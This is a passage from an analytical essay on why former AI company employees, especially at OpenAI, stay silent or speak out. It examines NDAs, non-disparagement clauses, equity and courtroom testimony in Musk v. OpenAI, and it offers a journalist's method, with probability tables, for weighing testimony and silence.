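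Regulators also seem to have heard more from whistleblowers in states that restricted NDAs. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang found that whistleblowers prompted significantly more federal safety inspections in those states.

### What carries over to AI researchers

The effect probably runs in the same direction at AI companies. Glassdoor reviewers wrote more freely once the law weakened their contracts, even though they don't give their names. A former AI researcher who criticises a company under her own name has more reason than the typical reviewer to take her contract seriously, because she is easier to sue. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee could also lose millions of dollars.

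The subject matter is less comparable, because the state laws freed people to describe unlawful conduct at work, while the most useful criticism of an AI company often concerns lawful decisions that the company keeps secret. The press study's result for financial news suggests that allowing speech on one subject does little to increase speech on subjects that remain restricted.

The size of the effect can't be applied to AI companies either. Holstead and colleagues found that the increase in non-financial news came from companies with larger workforces, where an employer has more trouble identifying who talked. An AI company may employ thousands of people, but perhaps only ten of them attended the meeting that Lena wants to describe. But the increase also came from companies that already attracted a lot of press attention, as the leading AI companies do. The small meeting would suggest a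 smaller effect and the press attention a larger one, and nobody has measured which matters more.

### OpenAI's release as a before-and-after test

OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, which provfides a rough test of how much the clauses explained their silence. If the clauses had been the main reason, many should have started to criticise the company.

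A few did speak more freely. Hilton disclosed his agreement the next day, and Saunders went from "no comment" to testifying before a Senate subcommittee. But public criticism remained uncommon. Of the 12 former employees who filed the court brief against OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025, the company had released at most nine, because Kokotajlo and Krueger never signed and Adler left after the standard clause had been dropped. Nine is less than 2% of the roughly 500 people who may have signed the exit agreement. The brief misses people who spoke elsewhere or anonymously, but even if three times as many released people had criticised the company in public, they would be only about 5% of those 500.

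Other things changed at the same time, and some would have produced more criticism even without the release. Leike and Sutskever had just resigned, reporters were calling former staff, and Kokotajlo was helping to organise a group of critics. The Glassdoor study shows that publicity alone can increase criticism. After the New York Times reported in October 2017 that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had harassed employees for decades, ratings in NDA-heavy industries in the three states fell within three months. This drop came more than a year before the first of the laws took effect, and it later faded.

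Other circumstances would have hidden an effect. Some people had left years earlier, and their criticisms were out of date. Some releases did not clearly allow people to mention the old agreement. The people most determined to speak may have refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, so the release could not change what they did. Everyone still had confidentiality obligations.

That last point makes the test especially hard to interpret, because one person can have two sufficient reasons for silence. Suppose ten former employees have a criticism they don't voice. The non-disparagement clause alone holds back two of them, confidentiality alone holds back three, and either would be enough to stop the other five. Releasing everyone from only the clause would free two people, ending only the confidentiality agreements would free three, and ending both would free all ten. Someone who saw only the release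 from the clause might conclude that it explained a fifth of the silence, although the clause would have been enough to silence seven of the ten.

The small response after May 2024 is therefore good evidence that dropping the clause alone leads to little named criticism. It is much weaker evidence that contracts in general don't matter, because the confidentiality agreement is also a contract. A better test would compare released signers with former OpenAI staff who left in the same years and never signed, but nobody has published the lists needed for that comparison.

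### Beth Barnes's ranking

Barnes gave the most detailed account of these pressures by someone who had signed an agreement. She ranked confidentiality agreements first, the companies' informal power second and the wish to seem neutral third. She also wrote in her comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she and many others had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond "small numbers of trusted people", so their public silence did not mean they had no complaints.

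Her examples show why informal power is hard to prove. A company could enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic than against her colleagues, or lie to them about her conduct. Each act would have an innocent explanation, and no contract would need to mention it.

Barnes said that worry about financial penalties had never affected her decisions, but her circumstances were unusual. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and in 2023 she sold all of it to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR. She was also "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take the equity back or stop her from selling it, so that threat probably didn't deter her. Hilton did know about the threat, since he signed to keep his vested equity, and he thought other people might not even have seen the non-disparagement clause.

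She felt the effects of confidentiality and informal power, so her account is better evidence about those than about how the threat of losing equity affected people who knew of it and had most of their savings in OpenAI.

### Fear, equity and neutrality

Research in other industries supports the view that fear of retaliation keeps people quiet whatever they have signed. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but leave employment contracts unchanged. Workers then filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely.

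AI researchers worry less about unemployment, because rival companies compete to hire them. They have more to fear from losing unvested equity, research partners or access to models.

Equity can also discourage a former employee from criticizing the company after the non-disparagement clause has ended. Lena's $3.75 million of vested shares would lose $37,500 in value if her criticism lowered the company's valuation by 1%, but one person's complaint would rarely move it that far. She has a stronger reason to stay silent until she has sold her shares, because she depends on the company's tender offers to sell them. That would keep her silent for a year or two, even with no speech clause in force.

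This pressure does not stop everyone. Hilton still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he called its use of the exit agreements highly inappropriate. In July 2026 Andrew Ho, a researcher who had just left OpenAI after eight months, wrote on X that the leading AI companies were overvalued and could plausibly lose half their value after going public. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho had about $700,000 of OpenAI equity, a huge proportion of his net worth. He said he could not legally sell it until OpenAI listed its shares and a further waiting period passed. He was also starting a business to sell training data to AI companies, so he was criticising prospective customers.

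Ho's complaint was about the companies' finances, though, and a company may forgive that more easily than an accusation that its managers are reckless. Hilton and Ho are also known because they spoke, so their cases can't show how many other shareholders stayed quiet. Anthropic's recent listing may provide better evidence, because its former employees will gradually become able to sell their shares without depending on the company. If that dependence has been holding them back, more of them should start to criticise the company.

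The wish to seem neutral can also keep people quiet, even when they have nothing to fear from the company. Hilton pointed out that people with leading roles in AI policy or safety evaluation have an extra reason not to disparage AI companies, since doing so may make them look partisan. A government official who calls one company irresponsible could damage her standing with all of them and with the public. Someone who replied to Hilton agreed, but argued that people in these roles sometimes have to speak strongly, and that a hidden personal incentive not to is then a serious problem.

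Many former employees may have no serious criticism. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, as Platformer recalled. People who risked their jobs to bring back a chief executive probably did not think he was running the company recklessly. But they were also protecting their equity, which could be worth millions of dollars if the company kept growing, and some may have signed because their colleagues did. Hilton thought that most people aren't inclined to disparage a former employer. If he is right, much of the silence would remain without the agreements.

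### Why the 2024 warnings seemed thin

Confidentiality can weaken criticism even when it doesn't silence the critic. When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared in June 2024, Platformer sympathised with its signers but complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their broad fears to the companies' products and policy decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like in practice.

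Suppose Lena wants to tell a reporter that managers refused her team two more weeks of testing in March, after an early test showed that the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Her confidentiality agreement covers those details, so she can say only that the company puts speed ahead of safety, which gives the reporter nothing to check. If the company denies the charge, Lena can't produce the emails that would support her, and readers see only a vague accusation and a firm denial.

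The contracts could explain why the signers gave so few examples, but not everything that Platformer found missing. The signers could have described how a careful company should test its models without revealing any secrets. The letter asked for protection for people who speak out, which 13 signers from different backgrounds may have found easier to agree on than a testing programme. Some of them worried mainly about AI systems that did not exist yet, so they had no incident to report.

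Confidentiality agreements also don't stop everyone who has specific allegations. In the same month, Aschenbrenner described the security memo that he said had led to his dismissal, and Saunders told the Senate about OpenAI's security weaknesses that September. Their disclosures show that some people will accept the legal risk, or believe that the law or the company's reluctance to sue will protect them. Someone less sure of that protection would have good reason to stay vague.

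### What secrecy protects

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Homewood and colleagues discuss these reasons in relation to outside reviewers, but most also apply to former employees. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could run the model without paying to develop it. Training know-how would help a competitor or a hostile government, and details of a company's defences would help hackers. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who found a flaw during a security review and later used it to reach banking data that Capital One had stored.

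These reasons justify keeping particular kinds of information confidential, but not a promise never to criticise, because an opinion based on public facts reveals no secrets to a thief or a competitor. Sockin and colleagues likewise conclude that non-disparagement clauses lack the economic justification that NDAs have in protecting trade secrets.

Many confidentiality agreements also cover far more than trade secrets. Holstead and colleagues cite a study of employment contracts disclosed in federal trade-secret lawsuits. It found that 97% covered everything the employer considered confidential, and 40% made no exception for information that was already public. Contracts that end up in court may be unusual, but OpenAI's exit release was similarly broad.

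A narrower agreement could protect model weights, code, training methods, unfixed security flaws and customers' data, while leaving employees free to say whether the company had kept its published safety promises. Lena could then reveal that managers allowed two weeks of testing when the company had promised four, which would tell a competitor almost nothing about how to build the model. She still could not publish the instructions that had made the model help with a hospital break-in.

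The test result itself is a harder case. Customers would want to know that the model had failed, but so would criminals, who would learn which ability to look for. A company could reasonably ask for time to fix the problem before anyone mentions it, as long as the delay has an end date.

Narrower terms may have drawbacks. Achiam feared that they would lead product teams to shut safety staff out of sensitive meetings. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that startups backed by venture capital hired fewer women after states weakened NDAs, apparently because the companies saw a greater legal risk, although they also promoted more women. By analogy, an AI company might hire fewer safety researchers, or tell them less.

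Other evidence is more encouraging. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 states that restricted NDAs about workplace problems while leaving trade secrets protected. Employers there filled vacancies faster and had fewer safety problems. Their profits also rose relative to their assets, though this evidence is weaker because it doesn't compare sites within the same company. Engstrom et al. (2025) found that after California banned secrecy about the facts in many harassment settlements, cases still settled. AI companies might likewise keep offering severance pay even if they could no longer require silence about safety in return.

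Barnes favoured clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even when they have to disclose confidential information. She also liked a more limited idea she credited to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A company would mark certain public statements as "underlined", and employees could anonymously attach public corrections to them. If the company had underlined its promise of four weeks of testing, Lena could add that the latest model got two. But she would remain anonymous only if enough people knew about the shortened test, and the company would still choose which statements to underline.

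## How to weigh testimony and silence from former employees

Suppose a journalist wants to know whether managers at Lena's company overruled the safety staff before a launch. She has a few critical interviews, a denial from the company, and many former employees who have said nothing. She could proceed in five steps:

1. List everyone who was in a position to know, including people who have never spoken.
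2. Record whether each person was free to speak, and from what date.
3. Separate what each witness saw from what the witness heard or concluded.
4. Ask what each witness gained or lost by speaking.
5. Treat silence as weak evidence, unless the person is clearly free to speak.

### Starting with people instead of quotes

The journalist has to list the people who worked on the launch before she looks for criticism, because critics are the easiest people to find. If she starts from published criticism, she cannot tell whether five critics are most of the people who knew or a small minority. She can collect names from technical papers and professional profiles, then ask each person who else worked on the launch.

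The restrictions on a former employee can change, so any record of them needs a date. Saunders's "no comment" in February 2024, before OpenAI released most signers from their non-disparagement agreements, is much weaker evidence of his views than the same answer would have been that September.

For this question, former employees are free only if they can say what happened at the launch meeting, so a release from non-disparagement alone is not enough. A company confident of its record could easily allow this by waiving confidentiality for that one subject. A canary notice, in which someone announces that no secret agreement binds them, helps with the second step but doesn't reveal what the person saw.

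### What 65 answers can establish

Suppose the list has 100 names. Five people say they saw managers overrule the safety staff, 60 who are free to speak say they did not, and 35 are silent. If all 65 speakers are right about what they saw, then between five and 40 people saw it, because any number of the 35 silent people might have seen it too.

If *y* of *N* former employees say they saw something and *s* are silent, the share who saw it lies between *y*/*N* and (*y* + *s*)/*N*. The table shows how this range changes with the evidence.

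| Evidence | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 say yes; the other 95 are silent | 5% | 100% |
| 5 say yes, 60 say no, 35 are silent | 5% | 40% |
| The same answers, but up to 6 of the 65 speakers are wrong | 0% | 46% |
| 20 of the silent people then answer, 2 yes and 18 no | 7% | 22% |

The 60 denials provide most of the evidence about how many people saw what the five critics described, although a newspaper would rarely print such denials. Without them, the critics' accounts would be consistent with everyone on the list having seen the same thing.

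The 8% of speakers who said yes would be a fair single estimate for the whole list only if the silent people resembled the speakers, and they may well not. Saying yes is riskier than saying no, since Lena would be revealing a confidential decision and criticising her managers, while a company is unlikely to sue someone for saying that nothing went wrong. The range from 5% to 40% avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about why 35 people are silent. For the same reason, 40% is only an upper limit, and the true share could be as low as 5%.

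The share of people who saw an event also doesn't measure how likely it is to have happened. One accurate witness is enough to establish that managers overruled the safety team, and the 60 people who saw nothing may have been elsewhere. If only eight people attended the decisive meeting, their answers matter far more than those of the other 92.

Suppose three of those eight former employees say managers overruled the safety team and two say managers didn't. All five heard the same conversation, so they may disagree only about the word "overruled". Perhaps the team asked for two more weeks and got two days, which some would call a compromise. The journalist would learn more by asking what the team requested, who replied, and when the model launched.

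### Testimony under oath in Musk v. OpenAI

Everyone in this example chose whether to speak, but courts can compel testimony. In an American civil case, either side can summon a witness to a deposition, where lawyers question the witness under oath before trial. A judge can punish a witness who refuses without a legal excuse. A private promise not to criticise a former employer generally doesn't count as one, and OpenAI's exit agreement also let signers obey court orders.

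Legal compulsion changes which former employees go on the record. Volunteers speak when it seems worth the risk, which favours people who are angry or can bear the consequences. For someone under a summons, staying silent is riskier than answering. Lawyers choose witnesses based on what each is likely to know and which side that will help. Some witnesses come willingly, so not all courtroom testimony differs from an interview in this way.

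The main example is the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a cofounder and early funder of OpenAI, brought in 2024. He accused the company, Altman and company president Greg Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial lasted three weeks in April and May 2026. The witnesses included Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and the jury also saw recorded depositions.

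Sutskever's deposition best shows what compelled testimony can add to the public record. He spoke warmly of OpenAI when he left in May 2024, and Piper believed that a mutual non-disparagement clause still bound him. Musk's lawyers deposed him on 1 October 2025, and parts of the deposition appear in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He confirmed that in 2023 he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He said he had thought they should dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year. The Wall Street Journal had already published an account of the dismissal, but Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to its reporter.

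Sutskever was one of three who left quietly among the seven safety researchers who departed OpenAI. His silence hid a serious complaint, though it was mainly about how Altman treated colleagues and may not have been why he left. When Musk's lawyer asked why he left, Sutskever said he had a big new vision that seemed more suitable for a new company.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, is not known to have publicly accused Altman, before the case, of deceiving her. In testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said he had told different people opposite things and had at times been deceptive. She had still wanted him to remain chief executive because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him. A short public statement could easily have left out either her criticism of Altman or her wish for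 him to stay.

Two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about Altman's honesty. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The press had already reported much of this, so the trial's main contribution was sworn testimony from named people whom the other side could question.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at the company, told the jury that she signed only because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her signature therefore doesn't show that she trusted Altman, though outsiders could easily have read it that way. Nobody knows how many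 others signed for the same reason.

### One witness behind several accounts

Sutskever's memo also shows why the journalist should separate what a witness saw from what the witness heard. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviews models before release. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Kwon, the company's lawyer, thought about such a review for GPT-4 Turbo.

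When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in this part had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had not changed his mind about the facts, but he said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge was.

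Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati testified Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. She had checked with Kwon. Both Peters and Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, report that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

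The same allegation then came up in expert testimony. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's board could not accept this from a chief executive. His opinion might help a jury decide how serious such conduct would be, but it is not evidence that Altman did it.

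Sutskever and Schizer relied on Murati for their accounts against Altman, so the three amount to one witness. Larger totals can have the same problem. According to DW, Musk's lawyer told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy. That number is weaker evidence if several of them based their opinion on the same colleague's stories.

Even Murati, who knew what Altman had told her and what she had learned from Kwon, had to infer that Altman was lying rather than misunderstanding the legal advice. A false statement about the review also does not prove that the model did not go through it. The best further evidence would be Kwon's messages to Altman and the safety board's own records.

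In her testimony about another launch, Campbell distinguished a breach of procedure from its consequences. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that a version of GPT-4 became available in India through Microsoft's Bing before the safety board had reviewed it, but that the model itself was not a huge risk. Her account supports Kokotajlo's 2024 complaint about a release through Bing, which Microsoft denied at the time. But someone who learned only that the model had skipped a review might think the danger was much greater than Campbell did.

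### What a witness stands to gain or lose

Witnesses often have financial reasons both to protect a company and to criticize it. Sutskever still held OpenAI equity, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to go easy on the company. But he had also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which might benefit if OpenAI's reputation suffered.

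The journalist can give extra weight to statements that cut against the speaker's interest. Murati runs a competing company, so her testimony that she wanted Altman to stay is more convincing than it would be from one of his employees. Campbell testified for Musk's side but said that Musk's company, xAI, probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

OpenAI's witnesses also had interests. Joshua Achiam, who had opposed part of the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, acknowledged under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). His equity is a reason to check his testimony carefully, but he had made similar arguments about confidentiality long before the trial.

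A witness with a personal stake may still be right. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the board was extremely concerned that the company had released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but McCauley, who has no such tie to Musk, also described the board's complaint about the launch.

### What lawyers and judges leave out

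Compelled testimony is also selective, because lawyers ask about facts that help prove or defeat a legal claim, and Musk's claim concerned promises about a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled in March 2026 on which evidence, topics and witnesses the jury could hear. She later barred testimony on human extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. She had good reason to keep the jury on the legal dispute, but doing so made the trial a poor guide to how much employees worried about catastrophic risks.

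Witnesses answer only the questions that lawyers ask and that their own lawyers allow. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to reveal the value of his equity, argued that questions about the board's process were irrelevant, and refused to make him available for more than seven hours. Sutskever also said he had written a critical memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers did not have. They said they would ask the court about it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's lawyers had never requested it.

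Each side then chose which parts of the recordings to play. Musk's lawyers played parts of Murati's and McCauley's depositions to attack Altman's honesty. OpenAI played other parts to show that the company's leaders had believed they needed huge outside investment. Someone who heard only one side's extracts would get a misleading picture of both women's views.

An oath discourages lying, but witnesses can still forget. Sutskever was deposed nearly two years after Altman's dismissal and often said he could not remember details. Honest witnesses may also see the same events differently. Toner described Murati as waiting to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she controlled its direction. Murati said in June 2026 that she had always been very clear about what she needed to do. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field thought that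 Murati's own documents mostly made her story more confusing.

Trial testimony also depends on someone bringing a lawsuit. Musk was rich enough to pursue this one for two years and had a competing company that might benefit. He tried to settle with Brockman days before the trial. A wider settlement would have kept the jury from hearing the witnesses, though the court had already unsealed parts of several depositions. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has faced a comparable trial. The public therefore knows far more about OpenAI's boardroom in 2023 than about its competitors' boardrooms, but this isn't evidence that the competitors were better run.

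The verdict did not settle who was telling the truth, so neither Altman's supporters nor his critics can cite it as a finding about his honesty. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, Fortune (2026) reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) adds that jurors deliberated for less than two hours and that Musk said he would appeal.

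### How much silence reveals

Most former employees will never testify, so the journalist still has to interpret silence. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that managers overruled the safety team. Suppose also that if they did, each witness has a 30% chance of saying so publicly when free to speak but only a 3% chance when bound by an agreement, and that nobody says so if it didn't happen.

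| Who stays silent | Chance that managers overruled the team |
|---|---|
| Nobody has had a chance to speak yet | 50% |
| One person who is free | 41% |
| One person who is bound | 49% |
| Ten people who are free | 3% |
| Ten people who are bound | 42% |

One former employee's silence reveals little, whether or not an NDA or non-disparagement agreement binds them. Silence from ten former employees is strong evidence that nothing happened if they are free to speak, but still weak evidence if they are bound by such agreements.

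The 3% figure depends on the ten deciding independently whether to speak, which is optimistic. Former colleagues may all stay quiet because they like the same manager or are waiting for the same share sale. The figure also depends on the ten really being free to describe the meeting.

### Correcting too far

Readers who know how contracts silence people may too readily trust anyone who gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk most of his family's wealth is good evidence that he was sincere, since he was clearly not criticising OpenAI for profit. But he made that choice before he knew what he would want to say, so it can't be evidence for any particular claim he made later, including his forecasts about AGI. Sutskever, by his own account, was also sincere when he wrote his memo, but he presented second-hand information as something he knew.

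The opposite mistake is to disregard people who left on bad terms. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and disputes his explanation of why, but his feelings about the company don't change whether he sent the board a memo about security or what it said. If the journalist obtained the memo, she could check both. The firing is a better reason to doubt his account of OpenAI's motives, which he had to infer.

If hearing a critic would make the journalist think worse of the company, hearing none should make her think at least slightly better of it. Contracts can make that change very small, as in the 100-leaver example, but they can't turn silence into evidence of wrongdoing. Sutskever's silence did conceal a complaint, but Musk's lawyers questioned him because they already knew he had helped remove Altman. They had no such reason to question a typical former employee, so we can infer little from his case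 about how many others are withholding complaints.

Many of the 60 people who said they saw nothing probably still own stock, which gives them a reason to protect the company. But the journalist would need some evidence that they were wrong before ignoring their answers, such as an email showing that one of them attended the meeting where managers refused the extra testing. Without their answers, the highest possible proportion of people who saw something would rise from 40% back to 100%.
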